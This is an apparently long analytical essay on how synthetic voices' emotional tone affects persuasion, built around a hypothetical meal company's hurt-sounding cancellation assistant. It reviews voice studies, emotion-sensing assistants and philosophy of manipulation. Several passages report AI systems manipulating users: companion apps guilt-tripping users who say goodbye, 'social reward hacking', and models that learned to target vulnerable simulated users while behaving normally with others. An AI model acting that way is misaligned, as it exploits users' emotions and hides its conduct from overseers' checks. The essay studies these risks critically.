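Van Zant and Berger used software to analyse recordings of how speakers changed their voices when trying to persuade. The speakers raised their pitch, spoke louder and varied their loudness more. In the first three experiments, they also spoke faster. Only louder speech and more varied loudness were reliably associated with more favourable attitudes among listeners.

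Another 44 speakers wore clip-on microphones, so leaning towards the computer could not explain any increase in volume. They too spoke more loudly when they tried to persuade, at 71.9 decibels against 70.9, but not faster. Li and colleagues' instructions to a speech model changed its volume by more than one decibel on average, so a company could probably produce the same increase with a prompt.

Turning up the volume would probably not reproduce the whole effect. When the researchers controlled for loudness and its variation, the effect of the persuading voice on attitudes shrank only from 0.10 to 0.09. Most of the effect must have come from something else about the delivery, perhaps which words the speakers stressed or how several features combined.

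The best vocal style may also depend on the decision. Loudness can emphasise a speaker's opinion, which is useful in a recommendation. When listeners mainly want accurate information, faster speech with fewer pauses may persuade better because it makes the speaker seem competent. On the telephone, likeability may matter more. Van Zant and Berger cite a 1986 study by Oksenberg, Coleman and Cannell in which interviewers with more varied pitch seemed more likeable and persuaded more people to take part in a long call. In the choice experiment, though, listeners who found the speaker pushy were less likely to pick the recommended task.

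The meal company's hurt voice is slow, low and probably quiet, so it has little in common with the voices that worked in these experiments. An assistant that offered the month's pause with cheerful conviction would be a closer match, and it might keep some customers without making anyone feel guilty.

### Meals read by two synthetic voices

*Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) tested whether synthetic voices can influence choices. In the experiment, 101 people heard short descriptions of four pairs of meals and chose the more appealing meal in each pair. The researchers used an older commercial voice, made by joining small pieces of recorded speech, and two more natural voices generated by neural networks. A control group of 28 heard only the older voice. For the other 73, the older voice described one meal in each pair and a neural voice described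 the other.

People in the mixed groups tended to choose the meals that the neural voices described. The association measured 0.27 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The reported p-value was 0.033, meaning an association at least this strong would appear about 3% of the time if the voices made no difference.

That p-value is probably too low. The test covers 146 cases, twice the number of people, apparently because it counts each person once for the meals they chose and again for the meals they rejected. A rough recalculation that counts everyone once gives about 0.07, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

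Besides naturalness, the voices also differed in speed, with the older voice speaking at 100 words a minute and the neural voices at 150 and 180. A separate group of 50 people found the older voice harder to understand, less enjoyable and less suitable for describing food. Participants may have preferred the meals whose descriptions they could follow easily, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about tone.

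Dubiel and colleagues also asked people what had influenced them. Among seven possible factors, the way the assistant presented the meals had the lowest average rating, below ingredients, health and familiarity. The voices may have influenced people without their knowledge, although those who had heard two different voices gave presentation more weight than the control group did, so they may have been partly aware of the influence. People may also have been right to rate presentation below ingredients, since the voice could have had a small effect and the food a large one.

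The contrast between old and new speech technology is mostly of historical interest now that natural voices are cheap. But Dubiel and colleagues suggest that a company might still use a less appealing voice for an option it doesn't want customers to choose, such as ending a subscription. The meal company's assistant could also favor one option with a single voice, by saying "cancel" flatly and "pause" warmly in the same reply.

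### Authoritative, friendly and emotional tones

*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects. The researchers used a commercial Chinese speech service to make female Mandarin voices that sounded authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain, each in a normal and an exaggerated version, and compared them with a neutral voice like those of ordinary assistants. Thirty-six people, with an average age of 22.6, used a mock website to choose and buy products and to judge answers, some of them false, to factual questions.

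| Task and tone | Neutral voice | Normal version of the tone | Exaggerated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target product, authoritative | 2.9% | 35.3% | 61.7% |
| Choosing a false answer, authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% | 76.4% |
| Intention to buy, emotional (out of 7) | 3.12 | 3.76 | About 3.23 |
| Intention to buy, urgent (out of 7) | 3.50 | 3.74 | 3.24 |
| Trust in a message discouraging returns or bad reviews, emotional (out of 7) | 3.06 | 3.67 | 3.47 |

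The paper describes the top row as an increase of 2,027.6%. The arithmetic is correct:

(61.7 − 2.9) ÷ 2.9 = 20.276, or 2,027.6%

But the figure is so large mainly because the starting point is close to zero. The three percentages match 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. If one more person had chosen the product when the neutral voice described it, the starting point would have been 5.9% and the increase 950%. If nobody had chosen it, the increase would have been impossible to calculate. The difference in percentage points is much more stable, at 58.8 in the published result and 55.9 with the extra choice.

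The starting point of 2.9% may also have been low partly by luck. In the factual tasks, between 23% and 35% of people chose the target answer when they heard the neutral voice. Such an extreme figure, from so few choices, would probably be higher if the researchers repeated the experiment, whatever tone they used.

Even a rise of 58.8 points is more than ten times the effect that Van Zant and Berger found on people's choice of task. Several features of the experiment could have enlarged the rise. Each participant heard many different tones in one session, so the contrast between them would have been obvious. Participants were not making real purchases, and an option in a distinctive voice may stand out from the others. The researchers also adjusted some texts slightly to suit the voices, so the wording was not identical in every version. The result is good evidence that an authoritative voice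 can affect choices in such a setting, but it is a poor guide to how many customers would buy something they did not want.

The emotional voice had a more modest effect. Intentions to buy rose by 0.64 of a point with the normal version, but most of that gain disappeared with the exaggerated one. Across all the tones in the buying task, Zhang and colleagues found no reliable difference between the neutral, normal and exaggerated versions, although the pattern varied by tone. One participant said that urgency was motivating at first but produced resistance when it became too intense. More than half of the 36 participants strongly disliked voices that conveyed false urgency.

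A friendly voice had mixed effects. It raised intentions to buy from 2.88 to 3.23, and in the factual tasks it raised the share of people who chose the false answer from 34.8% to 55.9%. But it lowered people's ratings of how much they trusted an answer from 4.91 to 4.42. An urgent tone lowered trust more, from 4.78 to 3.85. Some participants said a friendly voice seemed too casual for serious information, or made it sound like a sales pitch. The emotional voice slightly increased trust in one kind of factual task and considerably reduced it in another. No one tone persuades best in general, because listeners also judge whether a tone suits the occasion.

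In the task most relevant to the meal company, a voice discouraged people from returning products or leaving bad reviews. The normal emotional voice raised trust in the message by about 0.6 of a point, and a friendly voice raised it nearly as much, from 3.29 to 3.85. The company might therefore gain as much from ordinary warmth as from emotion. The emotional voice conveyed feelings such as joy and sympathy, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an assistant sounded hurt.

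Participants identified 76.1% of the tones correctly when the researchers tested them at the end, which agrees with Van Zant and Berger's finding that a voice can influence people who notice the attempt. In interviews, 22 of the 36 said the voice had been important to their intentions to buy. What people say influenced them depends heavily on how researchers ask, however. Dubiel and colleagues' participants gave voice much less weight, but they rated it alongside six other factors, whereas Zhang and colleagues replayed people's sessions and asked them specifically about the voices.

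### Speeding up a single word

A company could also try to influence a decision by changing only how the word for one option is spoken. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) tested this with spoken requests for personal data. Each request described the data an imaginary fitness app would collect and ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept". In one version, "Accept" was spoken 20% faster than normal, and in another, "Decline" was. Earlier listening tests had indicated that a change of this size still sounded natural.

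The researchers expected the word spoken faster to be less prominent, which would lead people to choose the other one. They analysed answers from 594 people in Britain, each of whom heard one version of one request. The least intrusive request asked for the user's fitness goals and gender and promised to delete them after the conversation. The most intrusive asked for medical history, which the company would keep for ten years and share with other firms worldwide.

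| Request | Accepted at normal speed | Accepted with "Accept" faster | Accepted with "Decline" faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least intrusive | 87.3% | 93.8% | 89.2% |
| Moderately intrusive | 39.7% | 55.8% | 44.3% |
| Most intrusive | 25.0% | 23.3% | 31.8% |

Contrary to the prediction, acceptance rose for two of the three requests when "Accept" was sped up. None of the differences between speeds within a row was statistically reliable, not even the 16-point gap in the middle row, because each group contained only about 60 people.

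Leschanowsky and colleagues then combined the groups that heard the two altered versions and found that they were slightly more likely to accept than people who heard the normal one (p = 0.047). The researchers suggest that an unevenly spoken choice may make people reflect less and fall back on habit. But they combined the groups only after seeing that both had moved in the same direction, which makes a chance finding more likely, and they advise caution. Since both changes seemed to favour acceptance, a company could not use this effect to steer people towards whichever option it preferred.

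The content of the request mattered far more. At normal speed, acceptance was 62 points lower for the most intrusive requests than for the least intrusive. People could evidently hear what was being requested, and most refused when it was too intrusive.

Afterwards, people who had heard an altered word were no less satisfied with their choice than the others, and they did not report giving the speed of the words any more weight. The experiment showed no clear effect on choices, so these answers may just mean that there was little to notice or regret. Had it shown one, they might have suggested that people were influenced without noticing.

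### Speech compared with text

In a separate experiment, Leschanowsky and colleagues found no sign that people agree to more when a system speaks to them than when it shows them the same words on a screen, as they should if voices were generally persuasive. They presented data requests from three imaginary apps to 343 people, either in writing or in a synthetic British voice, and asked how likely they were to accept, from 0 to 100.

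People were less willing to accept the spoken requests, although the difference was statistically reliable only for the moderately intrusive ones. They did not rate the spoken requests as reliably more intrusive or harder to understand. Written comments may help explain the lower acceptance. Several people who heard the more intrusive requests wanted something in writing or a link to further details, and one said that an AI voice did not inspire confidence. The researchers think the content of the most intrusive requests may have been so off-putting that the form no longer mattered.

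Earlier comparisons, which Leschanowsky and colleagues review, point in different directions:

- In a customer-service setting, Ischen and colleagues (2022) found that voice demanded more mental effort than text, which encouraged critical thinking and made the message less persuasive.
- In a search for information, Rzepka and colleagues (2022) found that people thought a speaking agent took less effort and was more enjoyable.
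- Gaiser and Utz (2023) found that people considered voice messages more credible than text messages, even when the information had problems with accuracy.
- Geipel and colleagues (2023) found that people had a more favourable attitude to a new technology when they heard about it than when they read about it.

The difference may depend on how much the listener has to keep in mind. A spoken description of a new gadget is easy to follow, but a spoken contract is over before the listener can check it, which makes some people suspicious.

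These comparisons cannot isolate tone, because speech and text differ in many other ways. A reader can skip ahead or go back, but a listener usually has to follow the speaker's pace. A voice also suggests a speaker with an age, a sex and an accent. If a spoken offer kept more of the meal company's customers than the same offer on its website, the reason might be that hanging up feels ruder than closing a page.

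### Large studies of spoken AI persuasion

Most experiments with synthetic voices have used recorded clips and a few hundred people at most. Two larger studies used live conversation. In *The Sound of Persuasion* (2026), Busby and colleagues put 4,300 people in telephone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents had the same prompt but were randomly given a male- or female-sounding voice.

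Earlier research had consistently found gender gaps in political persuasion, but men and women tend to differ both in how they sound and in how they argue, so researchers could not tell which difference was responsible. The experiment separated the two by giving the same AI agent different voices. Overall, the male and female voices were about equally persuasive. However, female voices, but not male ones, were less persuasive when used to argue for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes.

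An average effect of zero can therefore hide effects that depend on the message. It could also hide the effects of emotional tone. A hurt voice might persuade customers who feel some loyalty to the meal company to stay but annoy those who think it overcharged them. If the company looked only at the average, it might conclude that the tone made no difference.

In the other large study, Frantzi and colleagues measured 616 people's attitudes to feminism on an 11-point scale and compared each kind of conversation with the control group.

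| The AI system's position | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |
| No assigned position | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |

The system changed opinions even without an assigned position, and it was never instructed to persuade anyone. The largest shift was almost a tenth of the scale, compared with about 3% to 6% for the persuading voices in Van Zant and Berger's experiments. The topics and the people were too different for an exact comparison, but ten minutes of spoken argument plausibly changes minds more than a livelier reading of a short review.

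People were poor judges of how much the system had influenced them. They rated it about equally persuasive whichever position it took, although how much it changed their opinions varied widely by position. They also tended to find it more persuasive when it flattered or accommodated them, but this was not associated with actual changes in opinion. A company or regulator that wants to know whether a voice affects customers should therefore measure customers' choices as well as ask for their impressions.

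The experiment does not show how much the voice contributed, because every conversation was spoken and there was no written version for comparison. Comparing with the control group does not isolate the effect of voice either, since its members heard no arguments and had nobody to talk to. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence on voice and text agents as sparse.

Neither study kept the words fixed and changed only the emotional tone, for example from warm to cold or from neutral to hurt. Busby and colleagues varied the speaker's apparent sex, and Frantzi and colleagues varied the position the system defended. Both measured the effect of a single conversation, and people who talk to the same voice for weeks may respond differently.

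In live conversation, it is difficult to change an agent's tone while keeping its words the same. Agents given the same prompt may still reply differently, because each reply depends on what the listener has just said. If the meal company's assistant sounds hurt and the caller apologises, the assistant will probably respond to the apology, and a caller who heard the neutral voice would not get that response. Any difference in cancellations would then come partly from the tone and partly from the words it prompted. Researchers could avoid this by scripting the reply that offers the pause and recording the caller's decision immediately afterwards, before the conversations diverge.

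## Systems that respond to a listener's mood and the effects of long use

Researchers who test a voice that sounds hurt try to stop the conversations from diverging, but a company may want its assistant to answer a caller who apologises in a different tone from one who swears. An assistant that someone uses every day also has many chances to learn which tone works on that person.

### The adaptive loop

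Adaptive audio can work as a feedback loop, much like a thermostat. The system estimates the listener's state, chooses a target state, and generates sound intended to move the listener towards it. It then observes the response and adjusts its next choice. It is less reliable than a thermostat because it can misjudge the listener's state, and the sound may not have the intended effect.

Suppose the user asks to cancel the meal subscription in a fast, high voice. The system estimates that she is agitated and speaks more slowly to calm her. If her next sentence is slower too, the system keeps the new pace, and if she snaps, it tries something else. The company could also save the settings that worked on this customer for later calls, or use the results of thousands of calls to retrain the model for everyone.

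*Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a research assistant that performs the early steps of this loop. It can respond to emotional cues in the user's speech and also accepts two numbers, each between −1 and 1, for the user's valence and arousal. These numbers can come from a camera filming the user's face, from sensors that record brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat or sweating, or from the user's own description of how they feel.

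A program that reads faces usually gives a probability for each emotion. Sympatheia turns these into a single position by averaging:

estimated state = sum of (probability of each emotion × position of that emotion)

For example, suppose sadness has a valence of −0.8 and an arousal of −0.4, while a neutral state is zero on both. If the program assigns a 75% probability to the user being sad and 25% to her being neutral, it estimates her valence at −0.6 and her arousal at −0.3. The assistant then responds as if she were moderately sad. One drawback of this method is that a user who is certainly a little sad gets the same numbers as one who may be very sad or may be fine.

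The assistant learned to use the numbers by training on about 18,000 artificial exchanges. A third of them paired a neutral question with a different spoken reply for each of 12 emotions the user might be feeling. The replies offered support instead of copying the user's mood, so a sad user got gentle reassurance. The researchers therefore built the aims into the training examples, and the assistant does not choose a target state for each listener.

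Dindar and colleagues found that features of the assistant's voice correlated with the arousal level of the user's stated emotion.

| Feature of the reply | Correlation with the user's arousal in Sympatheia | In the model it was built from |
|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Variation in pitch | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Speaking rate | 0.29 | 0.06 |

An excited user would tend to get a higher, livelier and faster reply than a tired one. But a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in speed, so replies to equally excited users could still differ considerably in pace. The system also changed its wording with the emotion, as well as its sound.

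Twenty people rated how well the replies suited the emotion the user was supposed to have. Sympatheia scored 3.86 out of 5 and the original model 2.23. For most other tests, Dindar and colleagues relied on an AI judge, which gave replies 3.39 when the assistant had information from a live camera and 1.98 when it did not. A heart monitor helped less, raising the score from 1.84 to 2.76. The judge belongs to the same family of models that wrote and voiced the training examples, and the researchers acknowledge that it may favour that family's style. All of these scores measure whether a reply seemed appropriate, and the researchers did not test whether sad users felt better after hearing one.

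Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a system that relies on the voice alone and makes more of its reasoning visible. One component transcribes the speech, classifies its emotion, and measures its speed, loudness, pauses and filler words such as "um". It combines some of these into a score for how certain the speaker sounds:

certainty = 0.55 × speed + 0.25 × (1 − pauses) + 0.20 × (1 − fillers)

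Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Speed is 0 at two words or word fragments a second and 1 at six. The filler value reaches 1 when fillers make up a fifth of what the person says. A caller who speaks at three a second, is silent 40% of the time, and uses a filler for every tenth word would score about 0.39. Someone who speaks at five a second with few pauses and no fillers would score about 0.84. The weights are a rule of thumb, so the system may score someone who always talks slowly, or is speaking a second language, as unsure when they have made up their mind.

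A language model then turns the measurements into a short description of how the person is speaking, and another model uses that description to write a reply and pick an emotion for the voice. If the speaker sounds hesitant, the system flattens its intonation to sound gentler and adds short pauses after punctuation. If it detects strong negative emotion, it makes the voice more expressive. On the subscription call, a user who says "I, um, think I want to cancel" could get a softer and more patient answer than one who says "Cancel it". This may be considerate, but the company would also learn which customers are still open to persuasion.

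Three specialists in empathetic dialogue rated 100 of PRISM's conversations about the same as or higher than those of two competing systems on most measures. As with Sympatheia, the ratings measure the quality of the replies, not their effect on a listener. Both systems can respond to a change of mood in the user's next sentence, but neither determines whether its last reply caused the change.

### How accurately models recognise emotion in voices

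A system that misjudges the user's mood will adapt to the wrong mood. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models and services on 280 recordings by 52 speakers. The speakers read the same scripts in several emotions, and the scripts were written to suit all of them, so the words revealed little about the intended emotion. Each of the seven labels had 40 recordings, so guessing would have been right 14.3% of the time.

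Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, at 44.3%. The average was 35.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 came last at 27.9%. The table combines the results of all six.

| Emotion | Share of these recordings that systems recognised | Share of these answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 76.2% | 24.0% |
| Happy | 40.8% | 39.7% |
| Angry | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Sad | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Disgusted | 22.1% | 41.1% |
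| Surprised | 15.0% | 36.0% |
| Fearful | 15.0% | 78.3% |

The systems labelled recordings "neutral" 45% of the time, although only a seventh were neutral. Almost half of the frightened and sad recordings received this label. The systems rarely used the label "fearful", but it was usually correct when they did.

Debaupte and colleagues also checked whether the systems could at least tell positive, neutral and negative emotions apart, leaving out surprise. The average score rose to 49.2% and the best to 66.2%. Four of the six remaining emotions were negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would have scored 66.7%, slightly more than the best system.

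The speakers were acting, all had American accents, and a single reviewer decided which recordings conveyed the intended emotion. The benchmark also has no scores from ordinary listeners. People in the experiments by Fan and Liu and by Bruder and colleagues recognised between two-thirds and four-fifths of the emotions in human speech, but they chose from fewer labels. The six systems did not include GPT-Live or Gemini 3.8 Live, either of which might do better.

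Part of the difficulty is that models rely heavily on words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested six audio models on speech in which the tone sometimes contradicted the wording. The models mostly followed the wording, and they tended to answer "neutral" when the words were neutral. A model may therefore judge a customer who says "that's fine" in an angry voice to be satisfied. *EmoBench-M* (2025) found that models still do considerably worse than people when given video with sound, including conversations and more complex social situations.

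These error rates matter more when the emotion is uncommon. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 callers are sad, and the company's system makes mistakes at the average rate in Debaupte and colleagues' test. It would detect 38 of the sad callers, but it would also wrongly label about 97 of the other 900, or 11%, as sad. Only 38 of the roughly 135 callers who got the consoling voice would be sad. Real callers are less theatrical than actors and mostly neutral, so the figures could be quite different, but false alarms would probably still be common.

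Small errors can also weaken the response. When Dindar and colleagues added random errors to Sympatheia's valence and arousal figures, the AI judge's score fell from 4.32 to 3.79 with errors of about 0.1, and to 3.30 with errors of about 0.5. Each scale is two units long, so errors of about a twentieth of the scale caused about half the drop seen with the larger errors. The researchers nevertheless take these results as evidence that the system tolerates mistakes.

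A wrong estimate of a listener's mood can make that mood worse. If the system classifies an angry customer as sad and speaks to her in a tender voice, she may become angrier. Feedback would help only if it were more accurate than the original estimate. A system that uses the same classifier to measure its success could mislabel her next reply as "neutral" and count the tender voice as a success.

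### The same loop for comfort and for retention

The meal company could use the same software for two purposes. In the table, the system on the left is meant to make the user calmer, and the one beside it is meant to keep her paying.

| Step | Aim is the user's calm | Aim is continued payment | What Sympatheia and PRISM demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the state | Detect tension | Detect tension or doubt | They can do this, with many errors |
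| Choose a target | A calmer user | Whatever state makes people stay | Developers set the responses in advance |
| Generate sound | Speak slowly and softly | Speak slowly and softly, or sound hurt | They can do this |
| Observe the response | Is she calmer? | Did she cancel? | Neither measures its own effect |
| Update | Repeat what calmed people | Repeat what kept people | Neither does this |

A system designed to comfort a caller and one designed to stop her from cancelling might sound the same to her for much of the call. If she is upset because money is short, both lower their voices. When she calmly says that she still wants to cancel, the comforting system has succeeded and can close the account. The other may then try to make her feel guilty, because it has failed to change her mind.

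The company with the commercial aim also has better data, because its records show who cancelled. Calm is hard to measure, and a system that infers it from the voice might count a user who has gone quiet out of resignation as a success. A system that learns from cancellations could learn which tone keeps people paying without ever identifying anyone's emotion correctly, so the poor scores on emotion recognition offer users only limited protection.

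No published test of Sympatheia or PRISM includes a commercial aim. The possibility of a complete retention loop is inferred from parts that exist separately. The earlier experiments with persuasive voices suggest that any gain from tone would be small, at least in a single conversation.

### How training on engagement could produce a hurt voice

A voice assistant can learn to sound hurt without anyone instructing it to. Speech models vary their delivery a little each time, so suppose the voice sounds slightly hurt on 10% of calls, and 53% of those callers keep the subscription, compared with 50% of the others. That is about the same gain as in the earlier piano calculation. The company then retrains the model to produce more of the speech that customers heard before they decided to stay.

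Out of 1,000 callers, 503 stay, and 53 of these heard the hurt voice. It therefore makes up 10.5% of the successful calls. If the next version of the model sounds hurt that often, and the company keeps repeating the process, the ratio of hurt to neutral calls grows by 6% a round:

ratio after *n* rounds = (10 ÷ 90) × 1.06ⁿ

The voice would sound hurt on half of all calls after 38 rounds and on more than 90% after 80. Actual training methods are more complicated, and a small company might have too few calls to detect the gain. A large company's engineers might see retention improve and never listen to enough calls to notice why.

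Ordinary product testing can have the same result. A manager compares several voices, keeps the one with the fewest cancellations, and repeats the test every few months. Each decision looks reasonable, and nobody has to intend to make customers feel guilty.

There is some evidence that models can learn such habits in text. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social reward hacking" for AI that exploits social cues, such as flattery and mirroring, to get better ratings from users. It cites a 2024 study in which Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate, and when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behave normally with the rest. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could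 easily miss this.

Williams and colleagues used simulated people and written replies. It is unknown whether the same training would change the tone of a voice, although nothing in the method limits it to words. The outcome also depends on what the company rewards. A hurt tone might keep a customer paying this month but lose them for good a few months later, and a model trained on a year of payments could learn to avoid that tone.

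### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) analyses 1,200 user farewells on six popular apps, the closest thing in the research to the cancellation call. The apps answered roughly two out of five farewells with an emotional appeal. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss.

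De Freitas and colleagues then tested these appeals in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, partly because people usually do little after saying goodbye. The appeals seemed to work through curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. People stayed to find out what the app had meant, or to object to it. The appeals also made people more inclined to abandon the app, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

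This research concerns text, so it does not show whether a message meant to induce guilt would be more effective in a trembling voice or would sound ridiculous. It also does not establish where the appeals came from. A developer might have asked for them, or a model might have learned them from fiction about clingy lovers. One of the six apps did not use them, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

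### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned the type of conversation: personal (such as reflecting on what one is grateful for), non-personal (such as discussing remote work) or open-ended. Participants reported on their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

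The conclusions changed between versions of the study. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, written jointly with MIT Media Lab, summarised the original results. Brief use of voice was associated with better well-being than text, but long daily use was associated with worse outcomes. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use.

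The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, were more dependent on it and had more problematic use.

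The revised conclusion makes better use of the random assignment. Participants were randomly assigned to use voice or text, but they chose how long to use it. Even if the groups were alike at the start, someone who talked to the engaging voice for an hour a day may have differed from someone who typed for an hour a day. Comparing heavy users across the groups, or adjusting for time spent, therefore no longer gives a fair experiment.

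The trial found no significant effects, but it could have missed small effects or a serious effect on a few people. With about 327 people in each mode, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations between two modes, though the exact figure depends on the analysis. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial compared ways of using one but did not test the effect of having one.

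For emotional sound, the useful comparison is between the two voices. Neither the March summary nor the revised paper found that the engaging voice did more harm than the neutral one. This is mildly reassuring about warmth, but we can infer little from it about a voice that a company has tuned to keep people talking, because nobody in the trial was trying to sell anything and the voices did not learn from each listener.

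The link between heavy use and poor outcomes could run in either direction. Lonely people may use chatbots more, or chatbot use may make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with friends. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some support for both. Increased use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected they felt. The study covered social chatbots in general and did not isolate the effect of voice.

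### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice

Phang and colleagues also looked at existing ChatGPT users, in a study that OpenAI carried out alongside the trial. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for three months. Each had been among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on at least one day. They used software to search more than three million conversations from these people and a random sample of other voice users for signs of emotional involvement, such as expressions of affection or requests for support.

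Most conversations had no such signs. Even among heavy users, only a small group had emotional conversations for a large share of their use, and OpenAI found that these people were significantly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users also reported slightly more distress than others at the idea of a change in the model's voice or personality. But the survey was an optional pop-up on the website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so many of the people who relied most on the voice may never have seen the survey.

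One in a thousand of the people who talk to ChatGPT each week is about 150,000 people. A system that adapts to individuals could strongly affect that many people while barely changing the overall figures.

In a preliminary analysis of almost 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, however, people assigned to text showed more emotional cues per message than people assigned to voice. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud, not that speaking makes people more emotional than typing. The preliminary analysis also found slightly more cues with the older Standard Voice Mode than with Advanced Voice Mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that people were not yet used to the newer mode, which had only just appeared.

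The software that searched the three million conversations worked from transcripts, so it could find a pet name or a confession of loneliness, but not a sigh, a warm murmur or a voice that dropped when the user said goodbye. OpenAI could therefore use its records to identify who had become attached to ChatGPT's voice, but not to determine whether anything in the sound had encouraged the attachment.

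## When emotional sound counts as manipulation

A voice can change what people do without manipulating them, as an emergency operator's calm tone does. So if the meal company's hurt voice is manipulative, it must be because of how the voice influences people or what the company is trying to do with it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why they are wrong. Many philosophers think manipulation is usually wrong but that strong reasons can justify it, as when an interrogator plays on a terrorist's feelings to find a bomb. Others use "manipulation" as a neutral term and judge each case on its facts. On either view, playing a manipulative sound may be acceptable in some cases.

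### Four accounts of manipulation

The simplest account of manipulation, that it bypasses reason, excludes guilt trips and nagging if taken strictly. In the strict sense, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation. The best example is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, in which a hidden "Drink Coke" message makes viewers buy a Coke without thinking about it. The targets of guilt trips and nagging, however, may think about them a great deal. A user who hears the hurt voice also still decides whether to cancel, so on the strict version the meal company would not be manipulating them.

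A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. This includes the hurt voice, but also graphic warnings about smoking and a smart suit at a job interview. The philosopher Jason Hanna suggests that the influence must also make the target's deliberation worse. This condition would separate a hurt voice from a calming one, but it requires a standard for good deliberation, and philosophers disagree about which reasons a good decision should reflect.

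Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it, or if it keeps people from becoming aware of it by undermining assumptions they can usually rely on. The influencer must also intend to hide it. Manipulators typically exploit a weakness, such as a tendency to feel guilty, but strictly speaking only the hiddenness is necessary. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes both hiddenness and the exploitation of weaknesses in its definition of online manipulation.

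Susser and colleagues' clearest example concerns Facebook. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked document about how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure. Facebook denied targeting advertisements this way. If it had, few teenagers would have known why an advertisement appeared at that moment, which is what Susser and colleagues mean by a hidden influence.

Open guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. In a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a holiday in New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She knows what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. Susser and colleagues reply that this is not manipulation. They argue that if Janice cannot resist, her father has coerced her. If she can, she has acted on a bad reason, but the decision is still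 hers. They say the same about friends who parade martinis in front of someone who is trying not to drink. The reply is consistent, but it implies that a company could stop manipulating its customers by making its guilt trips more obvious.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk also objects that if an influence stops being manipulation once the target sees through it, then whether a salesman manipulates a customer depends on how alert the customer is. Klenk thinks it should depend on what the salesman does. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also defining "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

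*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) treats manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. The standard is the influencer's own view of these ideals, so people act manipulatively only if they try to produce a state that they themselves consider faulty.

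Noggle's account explains sulking well. In his example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks until she gives in. She already knew which food he preferred, so he hasn't deceived her. He has used her sympathy to make his preference count for more than he knows it should. A company that makes its assistant sound hurt uses the listener's sympathy in a very similar way.

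Sincere influencers are a difficulty for Noggle's account. Janice's father thinks she ought to feel guilty, so the account implies that he isn't manipulating her. Noggle accepts such results and compares them to lying, since a person who sincerely says something false isn't a liar. Another difficulty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nagging and charm can work without producing any faulty belief or feeling. Some philosophers therefore treat pressure as a separate kind of manipulation. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader theory in which manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement.

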